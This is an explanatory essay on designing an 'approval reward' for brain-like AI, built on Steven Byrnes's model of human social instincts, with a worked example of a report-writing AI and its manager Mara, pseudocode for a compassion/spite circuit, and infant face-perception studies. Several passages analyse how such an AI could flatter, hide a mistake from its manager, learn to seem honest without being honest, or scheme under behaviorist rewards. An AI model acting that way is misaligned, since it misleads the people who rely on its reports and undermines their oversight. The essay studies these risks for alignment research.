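# Approval reward computed from an agent's own model of other minds

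## What an approval reward is and why approval must be inferred

An approval reward is a built-in signal that makes an agent feel good when others think well of it and bad when they think ill of it. The agent can be a person, or a machine that learns from rewards in roughly the way people do. For the machine, "feel good" may mean only that the signal strengthens whatever triggered it. In *Social drives 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the human version and traces much of ordinary behavior to it. People seek credit and avoid blame. They adopt the tastes of those they admire, and feel a little proud in baggy jeans because their friends would like the jeans. The effect depends heavily on whose opinion is involved. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

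Byrnes studies the signal because it might be worth building into machines. In people, it seems to encourage honesty, helpfulness and respect for what others want. It also encourages sycophancy and softening bad news, so copying it directly into a machine would be risky. In the discussion under *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes reports "strong concerns" that an approval reward would fail in an advanced AI, but has no proof that it must.

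Nobody can observe another person's opinion, so an approval reward has to be triggered by what the agent infers about the other person. That inference can be wrong.

### The parts of a learning agent

A *reward* is a number that a learning agent receives from moment to moment, positive when things go well and negative when they go badly. The sweetness of a biscuit is a positive reward for a hungry child, and the pain of a stubbed toe is a negative one.

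The *reward function* is the fixed rule that produces these numbers. Byrnes, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), gives the simple example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games and gets +1 for a win and –1 for a loss. Swapping the two signs would be a tiny change to the code, but the same program would then become very good at losing.

An *innate drive* is an unlearned part of the human reward function. For example, eating when hungry feels good to a newborn, who knows nothing about nutrition.

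The *world model* is the agent's learned picture of how things are and what will happen next. Someone who lifts a milk carton that turns out to be empty jerks it upward because their brain predicted a full one. Errors like this train the world model without any reward, a process called self-supervised predictive learning. The world model also includes other people's minds. For example, a father who hears the front door slam may know at once that his child's exam went badly.

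The *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward a plan will lead to. It can disagree with the reward function. In an example from Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025), the human reward function would score a highly addictive drug as good, but many people refuse to try it because their value function rates the prospect of addiction as bad. Some people with a drinking problem even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

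An agent plans using its value function, which training gradually fits to the rewards that actually arrived. So if an approval reward fires whenever the agent misreads people in its own favour, the agent gets undeserved satisfaction in the moment and also comes to want the situations in which it misreads them.

Byrnes argues in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025) that the wish for approval is an innate drive, mostly on the basis of everyday observations. Small children crave admiration even when it gains them nothing. The wish seems to appear in every culture, and its strength varies between people much as sensitivity to pain does, with some psychopaths having almost none. Byrnes would also be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his actual goals. These observations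 don't quite rule out a learned taste, since a child who has found that popular people are good to be near could carry the habit over to film stars. Byrnes also acknowledges that science has not yet identified some of the groups of neurons his theory needs. The dispute matters less to a designer than to a neuroscientist, because whoever writes a machine's reward function decides which drives are innate in it.

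*Brain-like AGI* is Byrnes's term for an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to invent technologies and carry through complex projects, that uses algorithms similar to the brain's. None exists yet, but Byrnes expects it to use some uninvented form of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". The agent would plan with a world model ("model-based"), and one learned part would choose what to do while another, the value function, rated the options ("actor-critic"). Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises the underlying view of the brain, in which a learning subsystem that acquires its knowledge during life interacts with a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that supplies the goals and rewards. In the machine, Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), the reward function is a slot in the source code where programmers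 can put whatever they want.

The picture is a hypothesis. When a reader asked why neuroscientists believe that the brain has a reward function, Byrnes replied that the claim is controversial and that the answer depends largely on how broadly one defines reinforcement learning.

### A concept without a label

Some things are easy to reward. Cells on the tongue respond to sugar, and their signal travels to the brain along much the same route in every baby, so a genome can specify a connection from that route to pleasure. Pain works the same way. Rewarding a win in a game is even easier for a programmer, because a line of code can check for it.

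Suppose an AI writes a weekly report for a manager called Mara, and its designer wants it to find Mara's good opinion rewarding. The designer needs a detector for "Mara thinks well of me", but no sensor responds to that. If the agent represents this fact at all, it does so as a pattern of activity in its world model, somewhere among everything else it has learned about Mara, reports, offices and people.

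Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that she thinks the listener is stupid. Certain neurons in the listener's cortex fire, and this is supposed to trigger an innate reaction in the hypothalamus or brainstem. The puzzle is how those particular neurons come to trigger that reaction. The genome cannot specify the connection directly, because the listener learned about Rita, politics and veiled insults during life, by finding patterns in sensory input and then patterns in those patterns. The resulting concepts did not exist at birth, and they are stored in different places in different people's brains.

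A learning algorithm does not help by itself either, because to learn to recognise disapproval it needs a *ground truth*, a signal against which it can correct its guesses. To teach a program to recognise spam, someone has to mark some messages as spam. Here, someone or something would have to mark the moments when Rita really does think the listener stupid, and it is not clear who or what could.

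Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem*. The symbols are the concepts in the learned model, which Byrnes describes as a huge data structure without labels. Grounding them means connecting them to something outside the model, in this case the right innate reaction. The problem takes this form only for someone who accepts that the concepts are learned from scratch. Byrnes reads many evolutionary psychologists as thinking that the genome supplies part of the structure, and concedes that a critic could take the difficulty as a reason to reject the whole theory. Rejecting the theory would help an engineer less, because a machine that learns its world model from data will have unlabelled concepts however the brain works. Byrnes's 2026 notes accordingly put labelling concepts first among the ingredients of an implementation.

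A genome can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a big spider, but not one that reacts directly to the fact that a big spider is nearby and out of view, although that is just as dangerous. The two situations are connected only by the overlapping ideas they involve. Approval is like the hidden spider. Innate circuits may well detect it partially, by responding to a face or a voice, but a smile is only a hint of an opinion, which can't itself be seen. Byrnes's proposed solution builds on this difference, with a brain circuit that uses such hints to train a reading of other people's feelings.

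### Actual, expressed and inferred approval

Approval can mean three things that are easy to confuse. *Actual approval* is what the other person thinks of the agent or its work. *Expressed approval* is what the other person says or shows. *Inferred approval* is what the agent believes the other person thinks, and only inferred approval can trigger the reward.

Suppose that Mara reads this week's report and privately rates it 4 out of 10. She does not want to seem harsh, so she tells the AI that it is a 7. The AI takes the 7 as the restraint of a demanding reader and concludes that she thinks it an 8. Its reward is now 4 points too high, and the excess has two sources:

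inferred – actual = (expressed – actual) + (inferred – expressed)

8 – 4 = (7 – 4) + (8 – 7)

The *expression gap* is the difference between what Mara says and what she thinks. Here it is +3 because she is being polite. The *inference gap* is the difference between what the agent concludes and what she said. Here it is +1 because of how the agent interpreted her words. Most of the error in this case was therefore already in what Mara said, before the agent misread it.

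The two gaps can also cancel each other out. In three rows of the table, Mara is the same polite person, but the agent interprets her differently each time. In the last row, she is terse and likes the report more than she shows.

| Case | Actual | Expressed | Inferred | Expression gap | Inference gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite Mara, generous reading | 4 | 7 | 8 | +3 | +1 | +4 |
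| Polite Mara, literal reading | 4 | 7 | 7 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Polite Mara, reading that allows for politeness | 4 | 7 | 4 | +3 | –3 | 0 |
| Terse Mara, literal reading | 7 | 5 | 5 | –2 | 0 | –2 |

An agent that takes every word at face value has an inference gap of zero but can still be badly wrong. The designer wants a total error near zero. Polite people overstate their approval, so this requires an inference gap below zero, meaning the agent infers somewhat less approval than people express. These numbers make opinions look more definite than they are, since Mara may have no settled rating until someone asks her for one. What she says is the only part of the sum that anyone can record directly.

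People can misread others even when they speak plainly. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes gives an invented but realistic example of an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game boss. The adult says beforehand that he does not care, watches, and says afterwards that he still does not care. The boy beams and thanks him. The expression gap here is close to zero, but the inference gap is enormous. Byrnes's explanation is that people assume by default that others feel what they would feel themselves, and that the boy, who finds the game thrilling, has not noticed that this assumption is wrong here.

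Inferred approval can also change when nothing outside the agent does. For example, an important person says something confusing, and an hour later the listener realises that it was a compliment. The listener feels pleasure only then, as a result of thinking alone.

Accuracy is also a limited goal, because an approval reward by itself requires only that the agent infer Mara's opinion correctly, not that her opinion be well informed. Suppose the report contains a serious mistake that Mara hasn't noticed, and she sincerely rates the report 9. An agent that infers 9 has read her opinion correctly, so its reward is accurate even if it hid the mistake on purpose. Byrnes worries about something close to this, and suspects that a learning agent would pick up "coming across as honest" sooner than honesty.

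### Scoring behaviour or scoring beliefs

A designer could avoid inference by rewarding what Mara says, so that the AI receives 7 because she said 7. Byrnes calls reward functions that depend only on outward actions and the visible state of the world "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist and that all such functions share a flaw. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, since an undetected lie looks the same from outside as the truth. Better detection does not obviously fix this. A prisoner whom the guards catch and punish after several escape attempts learns which attempts fail, and would still walk out if a riot left the gate open. Applied to Mara, the argument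 is that rewarding spoken 7s teaches the AI to do whatever produces them, which includes writing better reports and may include flattery.

The alternative is to score what the agent believes, which requires giving the reward function access to the agent's world model. Its input is then the inferred 8 instead of the spoken 7. The curiosity reward, a simple example found in textbooks, rewards an agent for encountering something new to it. Byrnes thinks the human drives behind sociality, morality and self-image all work this way too.

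The difference appears once Mara's AI learns that she gives everybody a 7. A reward based on what she says stays the same, but a reward based on the agent's belief about her approval drops, because the agent no longer thinks a 7 means much. Flattery also becomes less appealing, because an agent that knows it charmed her into giving a 10 knows that the 10 means little. This advantage lasts only as long as the agent's beliefs are accurate. Wrongly believing that Mara is pleased now produces as much reward as writing a good report, and nobody can check that reward against a record, as they could with the 7 she spoke. A reward also isn't safer just because it is computed from the agent's internal state. Byrnes notes that curiosity, the standard example of such a reward, makes an AI's motives harder to control.

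Byrnes argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that today's large language models get their abilities mostly from imitating text. The rewards that then refine them come from outside the model, either from an automatic check of the answer or from a separate reward model that scores the text. A reward that scores an agent's own beliefs about other minds is therefore a proposal for a different kind of system.

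There is some reason to expect that a reward an agent computes from its own picture of other minds will err in the agent's favour. Byrnes lists circumstances in which a person can meet with disapproval without being hurt by it, including when the person mistakenly feels that the other is reacting well. Because disapproval hurts, Byrnes adds, people have a motive to bring such circumstances about. In the LessWrong post *On Steven Byrnes' ruthless ASI, (dis)analogies with humans*, a critic expects "wishful thinking-like errors" to corrupt the beliefs of an AI whose own copies help to train it. Byrnes suggests, plausibly, in notes from 2026 that false beliefs would not survive long in a very capable system. An agent that overrates Mara's opinion, for example, will keep predicting praise and renewed commissions that do not come. How strong each of these pressures is and what would keep the reward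 accurate remain open questions.

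## Connecting a learned belief about someone's opinion to an innate reward

Byrnes's answer to the labelling problem starts from the reactions a brain can have to a face or a voice before it knows anything about the person. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) describes a hypothetical brain circuit, the *compassion / spite circuit*, that produces reward based on whether another person seems to feel good or bad. The circuit doesn't represent approval, but it ends up rewarding approval because of when it fires.

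### How the circuit picks up another person's feeling

The brainstem contains crude innate detectors, such as one for spiders that responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, so a centipede can set it off and a motionless venomous spider may not. Byrnes argues that almost all animals also have detectors for their own species, since almost all have innate ways of mating, fighting, huddling or raising young. In people, these would respond to things like faces and voices. When one fires, it triggers what Byrnes now calls the *social attention reflex*, a brief, involuntary turn of attention towards the person.

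The detectors work only on what the senses pick up at that moment. *Short-term predictors* extend their reach. Each predictor receives a *context*, meaning some of the activity in the world model, and produces an *output*, a guess about whether an innate reaction is about to happen. A third signal, the *supervisor*, shows whether it did happen. The predictor then adjusts itself to reduce the error:

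error = supervisor – output

After a few encounters with spiders, the word "spider" or the sight of a cobweb produces some output. That output can trigger the innate reaction by itself, which is why people tense up when they hear that there is a spider behind them. In the same way, the thought of Mara can trigger the social attention reflex while she is on holiday.

This learning is gradual. If a spider once jumps off an exercise bike in a dim basement, the predictor treats the bike, the basement and the dim light each as weak evidence of danger. A different bike in a bright gym will hardly bother the person. It would if spiders had jumped off five different bikes, but a long run of harmless bikes would weaken the link again.

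So far the circuit can detect a person, but not what the person feels. To do that, it needs to find the agent's concepts of feelings. People learn these concepts from *interoception*, the sense of one's own body, including a racing heart, warmth and pain. These concepts also have no labels. Byrnes proposes a short-term predictor that takes them as its context and the brain's own pleasure signal as its supervisor. It learns to respond to whichever concept accompanies pleasure, wherever that concept is in the cortex. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to find a concept inside a neural network.

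The predictor should learn only while the person is paying attention to their own body. Someone reading a novel about a hero's rage has the concept of rage active but may feel only mild anger, or none. A predictor that kept learning during the reading would gradually lose the connection between the concept and the feeling. In Byrnes's design, the brainstem sets the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment, to zero when the person's attention is elsewhere, so the predictor still produces output but does not change.

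The social attention reflex turns attention away from the observer's own body for a fraction of a second. The concepts of feelings then no longer have to match what the observer is feeling, so they can instead fit the rest of the thought, which is about the other person. Suppose Zoe walks in looking tense. The observer's world model connects her expression with stress, which activates the concept of stress, and the predictor that learned from the observer's own stress responds. Because the reflex has just fired, a gate opens and the brainstem treats this response as information about Zoe.

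Zoe may also be a tyrannical boss. A separate predictor, which works from sights and sounds, learns that meetings with her stress the observer. If she comes in relaxed, that predictor still signals stress while the gated predictor signals calm, and the brainstem receives both signals.

People learn what a smile means in the same way. They notice that they smile when pleased, so their world model connects smiling with pleasure. When someone else smiles, the concept of smiling weakly activates the concept of pleasure and the predictor responds, so the genome does not have to specify what a smile means.

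The circuit can pick up feelings but not thoughts or perceptions, because the brainstem works with a small, fixed set of signals such as pleasure, arousal and body temperature. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the brainstem can't use that fact, because it has no signal for a saxophone. In the AI that writes weekly reports, such a circuit could register that Mara is pleased, but not that she finds the second page well argued.

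### From a feeling to a reward

The circuit's response then depends on whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is unpleasant. For an enemy, these responses are reversed, which produces spite. Byrnes is unsure how the brain sets this parameter, but suspects that people who make one's life better tend to shift towards "friend". The setting can also change within a second or two. In his example, someone who says that Genghis Khan killed a catastrophic number of people but was a talented leader treats him as an enemy in the first half of the sentence and a friend in the second.

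*Arousal*, a momentary jump in alertness, sets the size of the reward. A neighbour and a boss may both be friends, but more depends on the boss, so the boss's mood has more effect. Byrnes used to think that people crave approval in proportion to how much they like or admire the other person. He now thinks the craving depends on how much seems to be at stake. The two usually go together, but an employee may like a boss only mildly and still badly want to impress them.

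Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams. In simplified pseudocode, it comes to this:

```
if a detector or predictor registers a person P:
    turn attention to P and away from the agent's own body
    feeling = pleasure_predictor(active feeling-concepts)   # no learning
    stakes  = the agent's own jump in arousal on noticing P
    sign    = +1 if P counts as a friend, -1 if an enemy
    reward  = sign * stakes * feeling

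else if the agent is attending to its own body:
    error = own_pleasure - pleasure_predictor(active feeling-concepts)
    adjust pleasure_predictor to reduce the error
```

Suppose Mara and a stranger seem equally pleased, so that *feeling* is 0.5 for both. If *stakes* is 4 for Mara and 1 for the stranger, the agent receives a reward of 2 from her and 0.5 from the stranger. If it regarded Mara as an enemy, her pleasure would give it a reward of −2. The multiplication oversimplifies how real brains work. Byrnes thinks, for instance, that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

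### Why the circuit rewards being liked

The circuit can reward approval as well as sympathy, even though its pseudocode contains "P feels good" and not "P feels good about me". It fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face the agent, or walks up and says "hey", and at those moments the other person is almost always thinking about the agent. Someone heard from the next room, who may not know that the agent exists, has much less effect.

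A learning agent comes to want whatever it had in mind just before a reward arrived. If most of the large rewards arrive while Mara is looking at the agent and seems pleased, the agent learns to want her to be pleased with it. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, according to whose feelings are involved and whom that person is thinking about.

| | Thinking about something else | Thinking about the agent |
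|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: the agent wants them to be happy | Approval reward: the agent wants them to think well of it |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: the agent wants them to suffer | Provocation reward: the agent wants to pick a fight |

The same circuit can therefore produce different characters in different people. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she grows up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare.

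The explanation relies on people who smile at the AI usually being pleased with it, but there are exceptions. For example, Mara may read a text saying that her sister has had a baby, then look up and greet the AI with a huge smile. The circuit gives the same reward as if she were delighted with the AI. A designer could require that her pleasure be about the AI's work, but "about the AI's work" is another learned concept without a label, which is the problem the circuit was meant to avoid.

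### How a thought alone can produce reward

All learning agents generalize to some extent. After a bad experience with a spider, an agent's value function will rate similar situations as bad too. But if the reward function responds only to visible spiders, the agent's caution about unseen ones will not last. When the agent sees a spider and closes its eyes, the negative reward stops, so it gradually learns that a spider out of view is harmless.

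In *upstream generalization*, the generalization happens inside the reward function. A short-term predictor responds to the ideas that the hidden spider shares with a visible one, and triggers real negative reward. This reward keeps training the value function to treat hidden spiders as bad, so the agent keeps avoiding them.

A compliment that the listener understands only an hour later produces reward by the same route. When the remark was made, the listener's model of the speaker did not include pleasure, so the circuit had no signal to pass on. After the listener reinterprets the remark, the speaker seems pleased, and thinking of the speaker opens the gate and triggers the reward, even if the speaker is miles away.

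Upstream generalization allows an approval reward to depend on a belief instead of a visible smile. It also lets people enjoy the approval of someone they only imagine, which Byrnes thinks is where pride comes from.

### When the agent's own feelings leak in

Because the pleasure predictor has learned only from the agent's own pleasure, the agent is likely to assume that other people feel what it would feel in their place. For example, if losing a game makes someone sad, their world model connects losing with sadness, so when they see Drew lose, he seems sad to them whether or not he minds. The association weakens if they notice that it predicts Drew's behaviour badly, but they may not notice.

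The boy who begged an adult to watch his video game is an extreme case. When he thinks of the adult watching, the concept of a thrill is active, and the circuit treats the thrill as the adult's. *Social drives 1* describes a similar error in sympathy, where people try to put others in situations that they themselves would enjoy.

Byrnes first called the boy's mistake a case of the *typical mind fallacy*, which suggests a false belief. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he instead leans towards "cross-talk between different thoughts". He gives no details of the mechanism and is still quite uncertain about it, but he considers the question very important.

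The two explanations have different consequences for a very capable agent. Suppose the AI is delighted with a clever chart in its report, but Mara does not care about charts. If the AI falsely believes she shares its delight, failed predictions will soon correct that belief, as they would any other overestimate of her opinion.

With cross-talk, the AI may know that Mara is indifferent to the chart. But when it thinks of her looking at it, its own delight is also active, and some of that delight passes through the gate as though it were hers. On the earlier scale, the AI could infer that she rates the chart 4 and still receive the reward for an 8. Better prediction would not help, because the AI already predicts her behaviour correctly, and a designer who tested only the accuracy of its beliefs would miss the fault.

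Byrnes's description of his own motivation fits cross-talk slightly better. He has a gut feeling that readers are as excited as he is by every detail of his technical posts. He thinks they probably aren't, but the feeling persists and motivates him to get the details right. This is only one person's introspection, and a half-corrected false belief might feel much the same.

Byrnes hopes that the error is stable. His preferred plan is to build an AI that dislikes confusion and loves understanding things, and he expects the leak to make it enjoy sharing what it has understood. If the effect came from a false belief, it would probably disappear as the AI became more capable. But for a designer who just wants the reward to follow Mara's opinion, it is a defect that the error persists however intelligent the AI becomes.

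### Building the circuit into a machine

Programmers would have to label the machine's concepts of feelings. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers three ways. They could copy the brain's method and give the AI feelings of its own, from which its predictors would learn. They could let it watch many videos of people and then search the trained model for concepts like "pleased". Or they could write the concepts by hand. Byrnes leans towards searching the model. He suspects that writing the concepts by hand does not make sense, because the hard part is how "pleased" relates to faces, voices and situations, and the machine has to learn that anyway.

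An AI that copies the brain by reading other people's feelings through its own may be bad at recognising an emotion it lacks. Fixing the friend-or-enemy sign at positive would improve on human nature by preventing the AI from ever feeling spite, but the AI might then have trouble recognising spite in people. Byrnes suggests that it might need a very weak version of spite, perhaps only during training.

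A designer who searches the model for concepts must also decide whether the predictor should keep learning afterwards. If it does, the labels will eventually fail to match what the designer intended in some situations, and the predictor will learn the wrong thing from them. If it stops, the AI's understanding will keep changing, so the old connection will gradually come to mean something else. Byrnes finds both outcomes hard to accept but, if forced to choose, would mostly keep updating the predictor, as happens in people.

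Other parts look easier, since existing software can detect human speech and a video classifier could recognise the people whose approval is supposed to matter. The timing of the circuit also affects how the AI should be trained. Videos can teach it sympathy but not a wish for approval, because the people in them do not react to it. To learn that wish, it needs conversations with people who can judge it.

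### How well supported the circuit is

Byrnes considers the background to his theory "rock-solid", and is equally confident about the innate detectors and the short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about gated learning and the readout of other people's feelings, which are newer ideas. The compassion / spite circuit is "much more new and speculative", and he expects it to be oversimplified at best. Approval reward depends on all of these parts, so an explanation of it can't be more certain than the explanation of the circuit.

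The revised *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) draws on research into innate visual processing in the midbrain, learning in the amygdala, and the brainstem's influence on attention. That research may support the components without showing that brains combine them as Byrnes suggests. He rewrote the sections on gating and the readout in May 2026, partly to correct errors. Animal experiments are still mostly inconclusive. Rats will free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it, which looks like the effect of a friend-or-enemy sign. But Byrnes points out that the rescuer might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

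The most direct test would be to trace the neural connections, and Byrnes suggests starting from one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, to see which groups of neurons might produce the social attention reflex. A complete map of a mouse brain would help, and he thinks one is possible within years.

Psychological experiments are less promising. In the discussion under *Social drives 1*, a reader proposed recording the cheek and brow muscles of people who think about a rival while prompts switch between the rival's good and bad qualities. If the friend-or-enemy sign can take only one value at a time, expressions of admiration and hostility should alternate without overlapping. Byrnes replied that an apparent overlap might be two expressions in very quick succession. The reader also predicted that stage fright would increase with the number of faces looking at the speaker. Byrnes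 said that he could equally well explain a positive or a negative correlation between stage fright and looking at the audience's eyes.

That answer is candid, but it means everyday behaviour only weakly supports the circuit, because the theory could have explained the opposite behaviour just as easily. Byrnes does make at least one riskier prediction, which he has not checked. He predicts that thrill-seekers and other people with low arousal should care more about status, relative to compassion, than most people do.

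### Other explanations of the wish for approval

People might also learn to want approval. A baby's parents smile when they feed and comfort it, so smiles could become rewarding by association, as money does later. In a similar account, *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* treats approval as a *reinforcer* (a consequence that makes people more likely to repeat what they did) and proposes that general learning mechanisms and a suitable social environment can explain why approval has this effect.

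The paper's main argument is that learning from approval is safer and faster than learning from consequences. A scolding hurts, but it can teach a child to avoid poisonous mushrooms without the risk of dying from one. A farmer whose crop fails cannot easily tell whether the seed, soil, weather or technique was to blame, but an experienced neighbour can object to the technique on the spot. This works only if the neighbour has no reason to mislead the farmer, so the paper assumes that people in early groups had partly shared interests. Approval also had direct benefits, since nomadic foragers owned little and a good reputation may have been their most valuable possession.

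These are good reasons for approval to be rewarding, but they apply whether genes or experience make it so. The paper itself allows that evolution may have favoured people who responded to approval. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues against the view that the desire for approval is purely learned. According to Byrnes, a learned desire soon fades if reward stops following it, so people should lose interest in approval that brings them nothing. Yet many people care what strangers think. The argument isn't decisive, because approval leads to other rewards often enough in ordinary life to sustain a learned desire, and the brain may not distinguish well between approval that brings rewards and approval that doesn't.

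The psychologist Cecilia Heyes asks the broader question of how people come to follow and enforce social norms. Many researchers think humans inherit mental mechanisms specialised for this. They point out that all cultures have norms and that children begin to follow and enforce them early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something the wrong way, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish an unfair division between two other people. Adults tip in restaurants they will never visit again.

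In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2024) proposes that people inherit only general-purpose processes found in many species. Heyes calls the explicit thinking about rules that is special to humans a "cognitive gadget", which each child builds through social interaction. On this view, parents and teachers pass on the rules and also help create the mental processes that handle them. Heyes offers the account as a framework for testing the two views against each other and does not claim to have proved it.

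Like Heyes, Byrnes does not propose an innate module for norms. In his theory, children learn norms largely because following them wins approval. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* summarises Heyes's earlier work, in which the genetic "starting kit" includes social motivation and some loose biases in attention. Byrnes's detectors could count as biases of this kind. The remaining dispute is whether the inherited social motivation includes anything as specific as a circuit that detects another person's pleasure and turns it into reward.

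The answer affects what a designer can copy from humans. If Heyes is right, a reward function will not be enough to produce human-like respect for norms, and the machine will need something like an upbringing. If people merely learn to value approval, a designer could leave out the approval reward and let the machine discover that approval is useful. But a machine that valued approval only because it was useful would have less reason to care about it as it came to depend less on people, whereas an approval reward in the source code would still operate.

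## Choosing faces, gaze, smiles and laughter as evidence of approval

An approval reward in the source code still needs a built-in starting cue, called an *anchor*. The anchor has to be simple enough for a programmer (or a genome) to specify in advance, and it has to accompany real approval often enough for the agent to learn the rest. Human babies seem to start with several anchors. Faces and eye contact indicate that someone is present and paying attention, while smiles, laughter, tone of voice and touch hint at what the person feels.

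### Faces

Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, describe a test of 24 babies who were 37 minutes old on average. Each baby lay on an experimenter's lap while she moved a white, head-shaped board slowly to one side. The board showed a face, the same features scrambled, or nothing, and the experimenter could not see which. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank board through 21. Adding scrambled features to the blank board therefore increased tracking by 19 degrees, and arranging them as a face added another 8.

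The preference seen at birth is absent at five weeks, when babies looked equally long at faces and scrambled faces. At ten weeks they preferred the face, and at nineteen weeks they looked at it least. Gradual learning would not explain this pattern, so Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms. CONSPEC works from birth and turns the baby towards anything arranged like a face, which ensures that the second mechanism, CONLERN, has faces to learn from. CONLERN learns what faces look like in detail and begins to affect where the baby looks at about two months.

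The newborn result came from repeating a 1975 study. An earlier attempt to repeat that study had only partly succeeded. In that attempt, newborns' eyes followed a face further than a severely scrambled one, but no further than a moderately scrambled one.

Researchers also disagree about what CONSPEC detects. *Newborns' preference for faces* (Turati et al., 2002) describes the original proposal, in which the essential property is three high-contrast blobs in a triangle. The review *Face Processing in Early Development* discusses a simpler possibility, that newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half. In one experiment, they preferred such patterns whether or not they looked like faces. But a later study of newborns' brain activity found a stronger response to face-like patterns than to other top-heavy ones. The dispute matters less to a designer, because a preference for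 top-heavy patterns would still direct a baby's attention to faces if most of the top-heavy things nearby are faces.

A baby can see a face within 37 minutes of birth, so Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017) tested babies before birth in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*. According to Scientific American, they shone three dots of light through the uterine wall of 39 women. Fetuses were more than twice as likely to turn their heads towards the dots when these were arranged like two eyes and a mouth. In *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*, Scheel et al. (2018) objected to the method and the analysis. One concern, explained in The Daily Beast's *The Viral Fetuses Recognize Faces Theory Is Wrong*, is that the mother's tissue may have blurred the dots into blobs. Reid's team replied that the blobs would still have been top-heavy or bottom-heavy.

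*At First Sight* (Ronga, Poles and colleagues, 2025) used a similar light source but tracked the lens of the fetus's eye with ultrasound. In 17 fetuses at 37 weeks, the lens moved in 66% of trials with the face-like pattern and 52% with the inverted one. A second experiment found a similar difference in younger fetuses, from 26 weeks. This support is modest because the analysis left out 23 of the 40 younger fetuses, mostly because they moved too much or too little. The researchers also counted lens movements in any direction, so the result does not show that the fetuses were looking at the pattern.

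These experiments support the idea that babies innately turn their attention to faces, but they don't show that babies enjoy faces. Morton and Johnson warn that "preference" in this literature refers to where babies look and does not imply motivated interest. Byrnes's circuit needs a face detector only to direct attention.

The newborn mechanism may also outlast infancy. Shah, Happé and colleagues found that 25 children aged five and six responded faster to a target when a face-like pattern had just appeared in the same place. However, Malik, Leung and colleagues, in *Stability of Individual Differences in Social and Nonsocial Visual Attention*, followed 77 newborns to the age of 14 months and found that a newborn's attention to people did not predict its later interest in people, although its general attentiveness did predict later attentiveness. This is consistent with a different mechanism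 taking over, but the newborns watched a live person and the older infants watched videos, which might also explain the result.

### Direct gaze

Eye contact is more useful than a face alone, because the other person is usually thinking about the agent when it happens. In *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (2002), Farroni and colleagues found that babies two to five days old looked longer at pictures of faces with direct gaze than at those with averted gaze.

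Newborns might prefer a direct gaze to a sideways one because it is symmetrical, since eyes that look sideways show more white on one side. *Premises of social cognition* (Guellaï, Hausberger and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 32 newborns, about two days old. Each baby saw a 75-second video of a woman talking. For half of them she looked straight into the camera, and for the other half she looked slightly above it, which left equal white on both sides of the iris. The babies watched the direct gaze for 58.6 seconds on average and the higher gaze for 33.1. Afterwards they saw photographs of the same woman and of a stranger. Twelve of the 16 babies in the direct-gaze group looked longer at the familiar woman, compared with 6 of 16 in the other group. An earlier experiment with a sideways gaze, *Cues for Early Social Skills*, had found this in 10 of 12 babies in the direct-gaze group and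 4 of 12 in the sideways-gaze group.

Symmetry cannot explain the newer result, but slight differences in the women's voices or expressions might, because they recorded a separate video for each condition. Experience might also explain it, since two-day-old babies have already spent hours being held and fed by people who look at them. Gaze may also have an effect only when combined with speech, because in related experiments newborns did not come to recognise a woman who had looked at them in silence.

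A gaze detector can also respond to things that are not people. PsyPost's *Robot's eye contact elicits human-like responses in infants* reports that infants react to a humanoid robot's eye contact much as they do to a person's.

### Smiles, laughter, voices and touch

The evidence that babies respond innately to smiles is thinner. Parenting Science's *The social world of newborns* mentions one study in which newborns looked longer at smiling faces than at fearful ones, but says that reading expressions is probably too difficult for them. There is better evidence that smiles are rewarding to adults. In 2003, John O'Doherty and colleagues found that attractive faces activated the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region that responds to many kinds of reward, and that a smile strengthened this activation. However, adults have had decades to learn that smiles lead to good things. Byrnes's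 theory does not depend on whether the response is innate, since he thinks people learn what a smile means from their own smiling.

Researchers have tested reward more directly with voices. In 1980 the psychologists Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer let ten newborns choose between recordings of their mother and another woman by changing the rhythm of their sucking. Eight shifted their rhythm toward the one that produced their mother's voice. The babies changed their behavior to hear the voice, which is stronger evidence of reward than looking. But they must have learned which voice was their mother's, probably in the womb.

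Tone of voice is more direct evidence of approval. In 1993 Anne Fernald played recordings of mothers' praise and prohibitions to five-month-olds from English-speaking homes. The babies reacted more happily to the praise even when it was in German or Italian, but not when it was in Japanese. A built-in detector for a warm tone could explain this only if it didn't work for some languages. The babies could also have learned the response, since they had heard plenty of praise by five months.

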